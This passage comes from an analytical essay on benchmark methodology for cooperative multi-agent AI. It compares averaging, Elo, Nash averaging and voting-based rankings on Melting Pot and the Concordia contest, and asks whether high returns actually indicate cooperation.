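The ranking of the designers' own baselines was also unstable. Between the two releases, ACB rose from last place to first, perhaps because PopArt was added to it, and V-MPO slipped from first to second. OPRE fell from second to last, even though PopArt was added to it too.

Agapiou and colleagues offer several possible reasons. PopArt may have helped ACB more than OPRE, and the scenarios added since the first release may be harder for OPRE. The team had moved training to different hardware and had to retune the agents, which may have affected the two algorithms differently. Their version of OPRE also averages what it learns from its co-players' observations, which probably limits it in games with many players.

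The algorithms, the tests and the reference agents all changed between the releases, so we cannot tell from the two rankings which change made them differ. Running the newer agents on the original 85 or so scenarios would at least isolate the effect of the added tests. Agapiou and colleagues warn against judging the algorithms by their rank.

### What the error bars cover

A score could have been different if the episodes had gone another way, if another training run of the same algorithm had produced different agents, or if the designers had built different scenarios. An error bar may cover only one of these sources of variation.

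Uncertainty from episodes is the easiest to reduce, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. This part of the error is about 4.5 times smaller with the 80 episodes of the contest's final than with the 4 of its development phase. Trivedi and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the top 12 teams and conclude from the small overlap that the teams differed significantly. According to Tešić and colleagues, eight of the weaker entries played only 20 episodes per scenario, so for the same variability their error from episodes would be twice as large. Tešić and colleagues also found no trend over the course of the evaluation in 81,600 episode results from 26 entries, as expected, since the agents no longer learn.

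The organizers also checked the results with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores that remain after the lowest and highest quarters are discarded. For example, eight episodes with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 5.3 have an ordinary mean of 1.25, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. Their interquartile mean is the average of the middle four, 0.75. One extreme episode can't distort the interquartile mean, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

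With this measure the teams kept their order but were much closer together, which suggests that part of the leaders' advantage came from unusually good episodes. Trivedi and colleagues take the unchanged order as evidence that the ranking is robust, and it is good evidence that luck in a few episodes did not decide the contest. But they discarded episodes, not scenarios, so the check does not show whether the order would hold with different scenarios. A team that scored 4 in every episode of a single scenario would keep its whole advantage.

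Another option is to take the interquartile mean over tasks. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) compared learning algorithms on four Melting Pot games and reported the median, interquartile mean and mean over training runs and tasks, each with a 95% interval. Trimming over tasks limits how much a single very high result can raise the average, but it also discards the worst results, so the score doesn't reflect how badly a population does in its worst quarter of scenarios. That is a serious drawback for a benchmark meant to test whether agents can cope with whatever players they meet.

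The choice of scenarios can matter far more than the episodes. For a flat average over $N$ scenarios with $n$ episodes each, the squared standard error is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N n}$$

where $\sigma_s$ measures how much a team's true score varies between scenarios and $\sigma_e$ how much its results vary between episodes of the same scenario. Suppose that $\sigma_s$ is 0.8 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5. With 51 scenarios and 80 episodes, the episodes contribute a standard error of about 0.008 and the scenarios one of about 0.11, fourteen times as much. Additional episodes would not reduce the larger part at all.

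Since all teams play the same scenarios, the reliability of a ranking depends on how much the gap between two teams varies from one scenario to another. An evaluator can test this by resampling the scenarios within each substrate, allowing repeats, and counting how often the teams finish in their original order over a thousand draws. Tešić and colleagues have published the contest data, so anyone could run this test. Four substrates are too few to resample in the same way, but dropping one at a time would show whether the winner depended on a single substrate. That seems a real possibility, given how uneven the top two teams were.

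The contest counted only each team's best submission, which adds to this uncertainty. The top-ranked team submitted one version that preferred red berries in Allelopathic Harvest and another that preferred green. The organizers picked the better submission by its score on the same held-out scenarios that decided the ranking, which favors teams that submit versions with different strategies.

Variation between training runs matters for the claim that one learning algorithm is better than another, but not for who won the contest, because the organizers ranked finished agents. Agapiou and colleagues trained each baseline three times per substrate, which gives only a rough idea of that variation.

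### What recent papers choose to average

Researchers outside the contest choose their own substrates and averages. *CoDreamer* covers Daycare, Coop Mining and two kitchens, and leaves out the test scenarios with unfamiliar bots. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Commons Harvest: Open, Clean Up and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether agents act out assigned personas, which it measures without using the focal return.

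Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, tested a new method called MRDG against three rivals. They chose one scenario from each of six substrates and reported the raw returns without an overall average. This was sensible, because MRDG's returns ranged from 0.75 in Pure Coordination to 233 in Clean Up. MRDG came first and a method called RPM came second in all six scenarios, so any weighting would put them in that order. But variation between training runs still leaves some uncertainty. In Stag Hunt, MRDG earned 14.6 and RPM 13.7, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.2 over four runs, so the gap is too small to settle which is better there.

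The ranking in Zhang, Imani and colleagues' *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) does depend on the average. They compared two versions of a new method, one based on a graph and one on a neural network, with several standard algorithms, including MAPPO and HAPPO. Their main table covers three games. Their full table covers ten: five matrix games, three kitchens, Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Partnership. The first two rows below are their own averages, in percent. The third uses the same scores but averages them within each of the four families of games first.

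| Average | MAPPO | HAPPO | New method, graph | New method, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three games in the main table | 89.8 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| All ten games, equal weights | 78.1 | 79.4 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| All ten games, by family first | 82.2 | 77.3 | 97.7 | 98.8 |

MAPPO's average is higher than HAPPO's over the three games, lower over all ten, and higher again when the five matrix games no longer make up half of the total. HAPPO's lead of 1.3 points in the second row is well within the standard errors of 3.3 and 3.9, which Zhang and colleagues calculated over five training runs. Some individual results are much less certain. IPPO, another standard algorithm, scored 30.7 in one kitchen with a standard error of 30.7, the result one gets when one run succeeds and the others score zero.

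In each of the ten games, some method scores 0 and another scores 100, so the compared methods seem to set the ranges. Adding or removing a method could then change the widths of the ranges, and so change the order of the remaining methods. Both versions of the new method score far above MAPPO and HAPPO under all three averages, but the order of the two versions reverses when the families count equally.

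## Elo ratings, voting and other ways to rank without averaging

Averaging scores requires a common scale, and the width of each scenario's range then acts as a weight. An evaluator can avoid both problems by using only the order of the agents within each scenario. For example, V-MPO earned more than ACB in scenario 1 of King of the Hill, which an evaluator can tell without a random agent or exploiter. The evaluator then has to combine the orders from many scenarios into one ranking.

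### Elo ratings

The best-known method comes from chess. Arpad Elo's system gives each player a rating and uses the difference between two ratings to predict how often one player will beat the other. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted chance that $i$ wins is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. After each match, the system corrects the rating by

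$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S - \hat{p}_{ij})$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, a player with a 64% chance gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. Agents that never meet can also get Elo ratings if the evaluator treats each scenario as a match and the agent with the higher return as the winner.

In the first Melting Pot report, Leibo and colleagues published Elo ratings next to the average scores. They calculated one set for the competitive substrates and another for the rest. V-MPO was well ahead in competitive games such as King of the Hill, while the three algorithms performed similarly in mixed-motive games. A single rating would have hidden this difference. Leibo and colleagues then rescaled each set so that the lowest agent had 0 and the highest had 1. A gap of 1 could therefore stand for 20 Elo points or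 500, so readers can no longer work out how often one agent beats another, which is the main attraction of Elo.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) also analyzes more general faults in Elo. Once the ratings have settled, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Agents with the same opponents and the same number of wins therefore get the same rating, whichever opponents they beat. Rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings, so Elo gives paper a 50% chance of beating rock.

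Such cycles also occur among real programs. One version of the Go program AlphaGo beat another version 70% of the time. The second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings.

Copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, so the three have equal ratings. If someone enters a second copy of C, B gets another opponent it usually beats and A gets another it usually loses to. B then ends up more than 100 points ahead of A, although no agent plays differently. The Concordia contest used Elo, and its rules disqualified multiple entries from one participant and team entries that overlapped significantly, which limits this kind of manipulation.

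### Nash averaging and duplicate tasks

Duplicate tasks distort averages in a similar way. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which the fourth task is a minor variation on the third:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Task 4 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

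The extra task reverses the ranking. Melting Pot has a similar problem with the five Clean Up scenarios whose bots all clean in response to others.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called *Nash averaging*, which sets the task weights through an imaginary game. One player chooses an agent and wants a high score, and the other chooses a task and wants a low one. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. The task player's probabilities become the weights, and each agent's rating is its weighted average score.

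For the first three tasks in the table, the equilibrium weights are 23/33 for task 1, 0 for task 2 and 10/33 for task 3. A and C tie at about 85.06, just ahead of B at 85. When task 4 is added, it gets a weight of 0 and every rating stays the same. Under this method, adding an exact copy of a task never changes the ratings. A near-copy may change them, because a small change in the scores can cause a sudden jump in the equilibrium weights.

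The example also shows the main drawback, since Task 2 has no influence on the ratings even though it differs from the other tasks and A does very well in it. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found the same effect when they applied Nash averaging to eight agents and 54 Atari games. Only four games received any weight. When they added a human player and a random agent, four games again received all the weight, but only Breakout was among the original four.

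Nash averaging also uses the sizes of the scores, so it still needs a common scale. With raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to a skiing game in which every agent's score is a large negative number. For Melting Pot, an evaluator would have to choose reference agents first, as for an ordinary average. The weights would favor scenarios that are hard for the best agents. This may suit someone concerned about the worst case, but the resulting average is a poor estimate of how agents would do in situations they are likely to meet. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from its users, who may have good reason to prefer other weights.

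The protection against copies originally covered only two players with directly opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any number of players and any mixture of interests. One motivating case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that compares pairs of language models on prompts from its users. Anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, so people could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that it handles well. Marris and colleagues suggest treating the leaderboard as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses prompts.

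Their method looks for a probability distribution $\sigma^*$ over the combined choices of all players, such that no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed choice. The rating of a choice $a'$ for player $p$ is

$$r_p(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma^*(a)\,\big[\,G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\,\big]$$

where $a$ is a combination of choices, $a_{-p}$ is the part of it that the other players chose, and $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff. The rating is the average change in payoff if the player always chose $a'$ while the others carried on as before. It is never above zero, and better choices have ratings closer to zero. Many distributions can meet the condition, so the method first makes the highest rating as low as possible, then the next highest, and so on. An exact copy of a choice has the same payoffs as the original and leaves all the other ratings unchanged.

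To apply this to Melting Pot, an evaluator would have to choose a goal for the player who picks scenarios, such as finding hard scenarios or ones that separate the agents well. These two goals could produce different ratings. The method also uses the sizes of the payoffs, so stretching the scale of one scenario's payoffs can still change the result.

### Treating each scenario as a voter

Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking agents with methods from voting theory. Each task is a voter, the agents are the candidates, and each ballot ranks the agents by their scores on that task. The evaluator does not have to put scores from different tasks on a common scale, and can give important tasks more votes.

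An invented example with three agents and three scenarios shows how the main methods differ. The evaluator gives the scenarios 4, 3 and 2 votes.

| Scenario | Votes | A's score | B's score | C's score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, although the order within each scenario is consistent. If each scenario had one vote, the example would be symmetrical, and no fair method based on order alone could rank one agent above another.

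*Copeland's method* gives each agent one point for every other agent it beats and half a point for every tie. Here each agent beats one other, so all three get the same score.

*Ranked pairs* considers the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. It first accepts B's win over C, by 5 votes, then A's win over B, by 3, which gives the order A, B, C. It discards C's one-vote win over A because that contradicts this order.

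*Maximal lotteries* assign each agent a probability, which comes from a game where two people each name an agent in secret. Whoever names the winner of that pairing collects its margin from the other person. If one of them always names A, the other can name C and win 1 point each time. The only strategy that breaks even on average, whatever the other person does, is to name A with probability 5/9, B with 1/9 and C with 3/9. In a three-way cycle, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and B's is small because C only just beat A.

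To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues place every agent with a positive probability on the top level, remove these agents, and repeat the lottery among the rest. Within a level, they order agents by probability. In the example, all three agents are on one level, in the order A, C, B.

| Method | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Weighted average score | C, A, B |
| Elo | A and B tied, then C |
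| Copeland | All three tied |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C |
| Maximal lotteries | A, C, B |

The disagreement comes from the cycle and from C's very high score in scenario 3. When one agent beats every other by a majority, all three voting methods put it first. Rainbow did this among the eight Atari agents, and all nine voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked it first. Only A3C changed its place relative to the others between methods.

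Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, the only one of the nine methods with every property they wanted. With this method, adding near-copies of an agent does not affect which of the other agents win, and an agent that wins in each of two separate sets of scenarios also wins in the combined set. Neither Copeland's method nor ranked pairs guarantees this second property, so an agent could come first in both the resident scenarios and the visitor scenarios, but not in all of them together.

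They also tested whether the rankings could predict new results, using 31,049 online games between human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. For each of 50 random splits of the data, they ranked the players on most of the games and compared the rankings with the results of 3,000 others. Copeland's method made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. But Borda, which awards points for each place in a ballot, did significantly worse than Elo, so not all voting methods share this advantage.

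### Elo and voting in the Concordia contest

The randomized settings in the Concordia contest, which led Smith and colleagues to rely on Elo, made raw scores incomparable both between scenarios and between agents. Elo corrects for differences in scale between scenarios. It helps less with differences between agents' settings, because an agent that haggles under easier conditions than its rival is more likely to win the comparison. To correct for this, evaluators must give all agents the same settings or average over many runs. In the contest, ranking agents by their average scores, rescaled by the theoretical bounds, gave nearly the same order as Elo.

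In the first stage of the contest, 25 entries and the rational agent, the organizers' baseline, played the held-out scenarios. The top five by Elo then played with one another and the rational agent in a final. Smith and colleagues checked the results of both stages with Copeland's method, ranked pairs and repeated maximal lotteries. The table gives each agent's place, with "=" for a tie.

| Agent | Elo, first stage | Maximal lotteries, first stage | Copeland, first stage | Ranked pairs, first stage | Elo, final | All three voting methods, final |
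|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 | 4 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Super agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 | 5 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| V2V agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | – | – |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 | 6 |

Cgcal, Fluffyagent and the Loss aversion agent took the first three places in the final under every method. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents led under every method, but this is not true of the first stage. In that stage, only Elo and ranked pairs agreed on the top three, and Megamind was the only agent in the top three under all four methods. Cgcal, which won the final, would not have reached it if the organizers had chosen the finalists by ranked pairs.

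The agreement in the final is also weaker evidence than it looks. The six agents had Copeland scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the first agent beat all the others, the second beat all but the first, and so on. When there are no cycles or ties, the three voting methods have to produce the same order from the same ballots, so together they provide only one check on the Elo ranking.

In the first stage, maximal lotteries placed Super agent, the V2V agent and Cgcal together on the second level. This suggests a cycle among them, which would explain some of the disagreement about second place. The tie for first place under ranked pairs is harder to explain, because by Copeland's count Megamind beat all 25 other agents, and ranked pairs should put such an agent first on its own. The two tables may use different ballots, or one of them may contain an error.

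The Elo ratings were very close. Megamind led with 1588 and the Loss aversion agent came fifth with 1562, which implies that Megamind would beat it only 54% of the time. The sixth-placed agent missed the final by 4 points. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo can be unstable when the differences between agents are small.

The change of co-players mattered more than the choice of method. Megamind, designed to pick whichever of its several personalities would best counter its opponents, was first or joint first under all four methods in the first stage. In the final, its Elo rating fell to 1433, which put it last, and it came fourth by the voting methods. So a ranking can be similar under different methods and still depend heavily on which co-players the evaluators chose.

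### What the order leaves out

Ordinal methods ignore how far apart agents score. In the invented example, C's score of 3.0 in scenario 3 counts the same as a 0.51 would. This helps if the 3.0 only reflects a weak reference agent, but it hides a real difference if C found a much better way to play. A tiny lead also counts as a full win, so a few lucky episodes can decide a scenario's ballot. Evaluators can reduce this problem by treating gaps within the margin of error as ties.

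The result still depends on which scenarios are in the suite. In the table of duplicate tasks, A beats both B and C in two of the first three tasks. Task 4 makes each of these contests a two-two tie, and another variation on task 3 would put C first. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because if copies of a task made no difference, an evaluator could not give an important task more weight by counting it several times. An evaluator who uses voting must therefore still decide whether the nine Clean Up scenarios should count three times as much as the three from Allelopathic Harvest.

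Another drawback is that a third agent can change the order of two others even if neither of them changes. Ranked pairs put A ahead of C in the example, but if B withdraws, C beats A by 5 votes to 4.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever choice of method can rule this out. With three or more agents, no rule that turns every possible set of ballots into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

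- If every scenario puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the scenarios order those two.
- No single scenario determines the whole ranking regardless of the others.

Few evaluators would give up the first or third condition, so in practice they give up the second. Lanctot and colleagues list maximal lotteries as meeting a version of the second condition, which is possible because a lottery does not have to produce a ranking. A ranking based on the lottery's probabilities can still change when a competitor withdraws. In the example, A has the highest probability while B takes part, but C wins outright if B withdraws.

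Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the agents. If each scenario's range is fixed in advance, as in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, the gap between two teams' average scores depends only on their own returns and the weights. If the tested agents help set the range, as in the two Melting Pot reports, adding an agent can change the order of the others. Fixing the range prevents this, but evaluators then have to rely on the reference agents used to set it.

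The effect of third agents on a ranking depends on the data. When Lanctot and colleagues added the human player and the random agent to the Atari results, the order of the original eight agents hardly changed under the voting methods. If the majorities contain no cycles or ties, as in the Concordia final, removing an agent cannot change the order of the rest under any of the three voting methods. But in the first stage, the order of the agents just behind Megamind could depend on which other agents were entered.

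## When a high return counts as cooperation

Averages, Elo ratings and votes are all based on the focal agents' own returns. They can show that one population earns more than another. Whether the higher return also shows better cooperation depends on what agents have to do to earn it in the chosen scenarios.

### From the definition to the formula

The organizers of the 2023 contest started from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Trivedi and colleagues add other agents and the condition that an agent achieves its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. In symbols, their measure of cooperative intelligence is

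$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S)\; dP(S)$$

Here $F$ is a learning algorithm, $F(\mathcal{M})$ is the focal population it produces for the substrate $\mathcal{M}$, $S$ is a scenario, and $P$ is a probability distribution over scenarios. The integral is a weighted average of focal per-capita returns.

The organizers use welfare to define which behaviors count as cooperative and to choose scenarios, but it isn't in the formula, so only the focal agents' returns affect the score. If two focal populations earn the same returns but one leaves the bots with far lower returns, both populations get the same $CI$.

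*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two perspectives on cooperation. An individual wants to achieve its own goals among others, while a social planner wants the whole population to do well. The contest's definition combines both perspectives, but the formula reflects only the individual's, so the planner's perspective can affect the score only through $P$, the choice of scenarios.

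An earlier pair of definitions has the same structure. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) defines competitive social intelligence as the capability to perform best where other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence as the same capability where they share the rewards. In both cases the agent tries to do as well as it can, and the environment determines which kind of intelligence its performance shows. This works well when all players share one reward, because an agent can then help itself only by helping the others, but in a mixed-motive game it can also help itself at their expense.

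### The argument from return to cooperation

To treat a high average return as evidence of cooperative skill, the organizers need three premises:

1. Each scenario allows an agent to reach its goals while promoting welfare.
2. Doing well in the scenario requires cooperating.
3. The agents have never met the test's bots, so they cannot have memorized a solution.

Trivedi and colleagues use premise 1 as their rule for selecting scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation asserted premise 2 when it announced the contest, saying that agents would have to behave cooperatively to get a high per-capita return, for example by sanctioning defectors or coordinating on outcomes with high welfare. It made the same claim about the Concordia contest a year later. The held-out scenarios are meant to ensure that premise 3 holds.

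There is some evidence that held-out scenarios help detect overfitting. Several Concordia participants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation, a gap that testing on the public scenarios alone would not have revealed. But testing with unfamiliar bots only rules out strategies that depend on knowing particular bots. An agent that always defects doesn't need to know its partners, and it can exploit a trusting bot as easily when that bot is unfamiliar.

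Premise 1, that joint gains must be possible, is easy to satisfy. Dafoe and colleagues consider the simplest games, in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these 144 games, the players have some interest in common, so the premise excludes little apart from games of pure conflict.

Premise 2 is far more demanding than premise 1 and does not follow from it, because an agent that can do well by cooperating may do even better by not cooperating. Trivedi and colleagues chose four substrates in which players need various kinds of cooperative behavior to reach the *socially optimal* outcome. But the contest rewarded a high focal return, which agents can sometimes get without coming anywhere near that outcome.

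*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) treats the two premises as separate requirements for a benchmark. First, all players must be able to do better by working together, and it must be rational for them to do so. Second, skilled play must depend more on abilities that promote cooperation among all players than on other abilities, such as betrayal or collusion. The board game Diplomacy meets neither requirement. Seven powers fight over supply centers until one holds 18 and wins, so one player's gain is always another's loss.

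In Mukobi and colleagues' variant, nobody wins outright. Each winter, players receive one point for every supply center they hold beyond their number of military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Players can therefore all score well by disarming, as long as nobody invades. For a simplified version with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that everyone does better if all disarm early. They also proved that, with an exception for one year near the end, no player gains by breaking the arrangement, because the others can punish the offender. After early disarmament, the others have to coordinate to punish an offender, so the higher-scoring arrangement also requires more cooperative ability.

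This directly supports the second requirement, but only in the simplified game. For the full game, Mukobi and colleagues rely on experiments in which language models seized fewer supply centers from one another than in ordinary Diplomacy. Trivedi and colleagues offer no comparable argument that high focal returns in their scenarios require cooperation.

### High returns without cooperation

Agapiou and colleagues describe some scenarios that are clear exceptions to premise 2. In scenario 3 of Territory: Rooms, a single focal agent plays among bots that do nothing. It can get a very high reward without cooperating, by taking advantage of their passivity.

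Clean Up has a subtler exception in scenario 0, where the bots do the cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal agents then maximize welfare by eating, since apples that nobody picks benefit no one. An agent that has never learned to clean can therefore produce both a high return and high welfare. The scenario penalizes agents that clean out of habit, so it tests whether they can adapt, but it cannot distinguish an agent that has detected that its help is unnecessary from one that never helps.

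Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena is the most familiar exception, because a player can earn more by defecting. When two players meet, the mix of tokens each holds determines how far it cooperates. If both cooperate fully, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Every player starts with one token of each kind, so a player that has collected four more cooperation tokens plays as if it cooperated with probability 5/6. Two such players earn about 2.8 each. If one of them had collected four defection tokens instead, it would earn about 4.0 and its partner about 0.7.

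In scenario 0 of this game, one focal agent visits seven bots that cooperate unconditionally, and it gets the highest return by defecting every time. Premise 1 still holds, because two cooperators earn 3 points each, which is the highest total a pair can get. The bots also use up the cooperation tokens, so an agent that tries to cooperate may have trouble finding any.

### Three strategies in a ten-round game

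A simplified game shows how much this affects an average. Two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 given above. The three strategies being tested are always cooperating, always defecting, and *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

Some bots always cooperate, some always defect, and the others cooperate until their partner defects once, then defect for the rest of the game. The table gives each strategy's return, with its min-max score among the three strategies in parentheses.

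| Co-player | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 50 (1) |
| Retaliates forever | 30 (1) | 30 (1) | 14 (0) |
| Always defects | 0 (0) | 9 (0.9) | 10 (1) |
| **Average score, three scenarios** | **0.33** | **0.63** | **0.67** |
| A copy of itself | 30 (1) | 30 (1) | 10 (0) |
| **Average score, four scenarios** | **0.50** | **0.73** | **0.50** |

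The defector wins over the three scenarios with bots, even though its presence lowers the pair's combined return in each. If the evaluator adds a scenario in which each strategy meets its own copy, tit for tat wins, although none of the strategies has changed. Averages of the raw returns put the same strategies first, so the scaling doesn't explain the change either. Over three scenarios, the defector averages 24.7 and tit for tat 23. Over four, tit for tat averages 24.75 and the defector 21.

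The scores also show which mixes of scenarios favor which strategy. Let $p_C$, $p_R$ and $p_D$ be the weights of the scenarios with unconditional cooperators, retaliators and defectors, and $p_S$ the weight of the scenario with a copy. Tit for tat scores $p_R + 0.9\,p_D + p_S$ and the defector scores $p_C + p_D$, so tit for tat is ahead when

$$p_R + p_S > p_C + 0.1\,p_D.$$

The defecting bots hardly affect this comparison, because tit for tat loses only one point to them before it stops cooperating. The result depends mainly on whether retaliators and copies together have more weight than unconditional cooperators. In the contest's formula, that balance is part of $P$, so the choice of scenarios helps determine whether $CI$ rewards cooperation or defection.

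### The case for the contest's measure

The organizers can reply that a sensible suite contains many retaliating bots and resident scenarios, so that cooperating raises an agent's return. The six public scenarios of Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena support this reply.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What pays for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, visitor | 1 | 7 | Always cooperate | Defect |
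| 1, resident | 7 | 1 | Always cooperates | Mainly, cooperate with one another |
| 2, resident | 6 | 2 | Always defect | Cooperate with one another, defect against the bots |
| 3, visitor | 1 | 7 | Retaliate for good after one defection | Cooperate |
| 4, visitor | 1 | 7 | Retaliate for good after two defections | Mostly cooperate |
| 5, visitor | 3 | 5 | Retaliate for good after one to three defections | Mostly cooperate |

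Only scenario 0 rewards defecting in every round. Agapiou and colleagues add that even there, a visitor does not know that the bots will never retaliate. Suppose an agent in the ten-round game knows only that its partner starts by cooperating and is a retaliator with probability $q$. An agent that always defects can expect $50(1-q) + 14q = 50 - 36q$ points, and one that always cooperates gets 30. Always cooperating is therefore better than always defecting if $q$ is above 5/9, or about 56%. If the retaliators tolerate two defections and retaliate after the third, the threshold rises to about 71%. Retaliators appear in three of the four visitor scenarios, so an agent that considers the four equally likely does better by always cooperating than by always defecting.

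The designers also randomized the length of episodes in the Melting Pot game so that agents cannot tell which encounter will be their last. Each episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after every further 100. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a player could cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. This would earn 32 points against a retaliator, two more than cooperating in every round.

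The baseline results support the same conclusion for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents, which share the group's reward during training, did best on its substrates. Prosocial agents did worse than selfish agents across the whole suite, but this is weak evidence that the suite rewards selfishness, since shared rewards also make learning harder. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well throughout Melting Pot, an algorithm would have to produce agents that balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances.

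Another argument for the measure is that cooperating skillfully includes coping with people who don't cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being too exploitable. The strategy that always cooperates gets nothing from defectors, so its low score of 0.33 is deserved. Similarly, most of the language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested reached high welfare by disarming together, but other players could easily exploit them. A test that measured only how well cooperators do among themselves would miss this weakness.

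However, the reply about retaliators and resident scenarios works only for games with enough of them. The passive bots in Territory: Rooms cannot retaliate, and Clean Up's altruists keep cleaning for visitors that never help. Each substrate had a quarter of the weight under the announced rule, so a well-designed Prisoner's Dilemma could not make up for problems in the other three.

Resident scenarios also help less if agents can recognize members of their own population. Consider a fourth strategy for the ten-round game that cooperates with its own copies, which it knows by an agreed way of moving, and defects against everyone else. It earns 50, 14 and 10 against the three types of bot and 30 against its copy. Its average score over the four scenarios is 0.75, slightly above tit for tat's 0.73. The resident scenario gives both strategies full marks, so it cannot separate them. Tit for tat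 is ahead only if

$$p_R > p_C + 0.1\,p_D,$$

which means that the retaliating bots have to outweigh the unconditional cooperators without any help from the resident scenarios. This was a practical concern in the contest, where the top-ranked entry could tell focal agents from bots. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, includes a warning about the same problem: agents that cooperate with one another while disregarding everyone else are colluding, and can reduce overall welfare.

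### Concordia's stricter condition

In the protocol behind the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues include a scenario only if it satisfies premise 2. They call a scenario *cooperation-eliciting* when agents do well in it if, and only if, they take the opportunities for mutual gain that arise. This definition excludes scenarios in which agents can do well by exploiting others, as well as those in which agents can take every opportunity for mutual gain and still do badly.

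In the ten-round game, this condition removes the scenario with unconditional cooperators, because the defector earns the most there, and the scenario with defectors, because they offer no mutual gain. In the remaining two scenarios, with retaliators and copies, the defector scores 0 and the other two strategies score 1, so a high return now indicates cooperation.

But an agent that always cooperates gets the same score as one that plays tit for tat, so the suite no longer tests whether agents can protect themselves. Under Smith and colleagues' protocol, however, an agent's pattern of cooperation should resist non-cooperative strategies, remain stable where possible and change only to a better pattern. They therefore included some uncooperative populations in the final evaluation, so the strict condition did not hold for every scenario.

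Removing temptation also makes selfishness harder to detect, because even a thoroughly selfish agent will cooperate with retaliators and its own copies when that is most profitable. A high score on such a suite shows that the agent can find and maintain profitable cooperation, but not how it would treat a partner it could safely exploit. This is a defect only if cooperative intelligence includes a tendency to cooperate as well as the ability. The contest's definition, which mentions promoting welfare, suggests that it does.

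The protocol also includes a different score, the proportion of players in the scenario (including bots) who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. Smith and colleagues classify strategies in advance as cooperative or non-cooperative, following the economist Thomas Schelling, who reduced complicated social problems to choices between two options. In the game about a strike, for example, the score could be the proportion of workers who stop work together.

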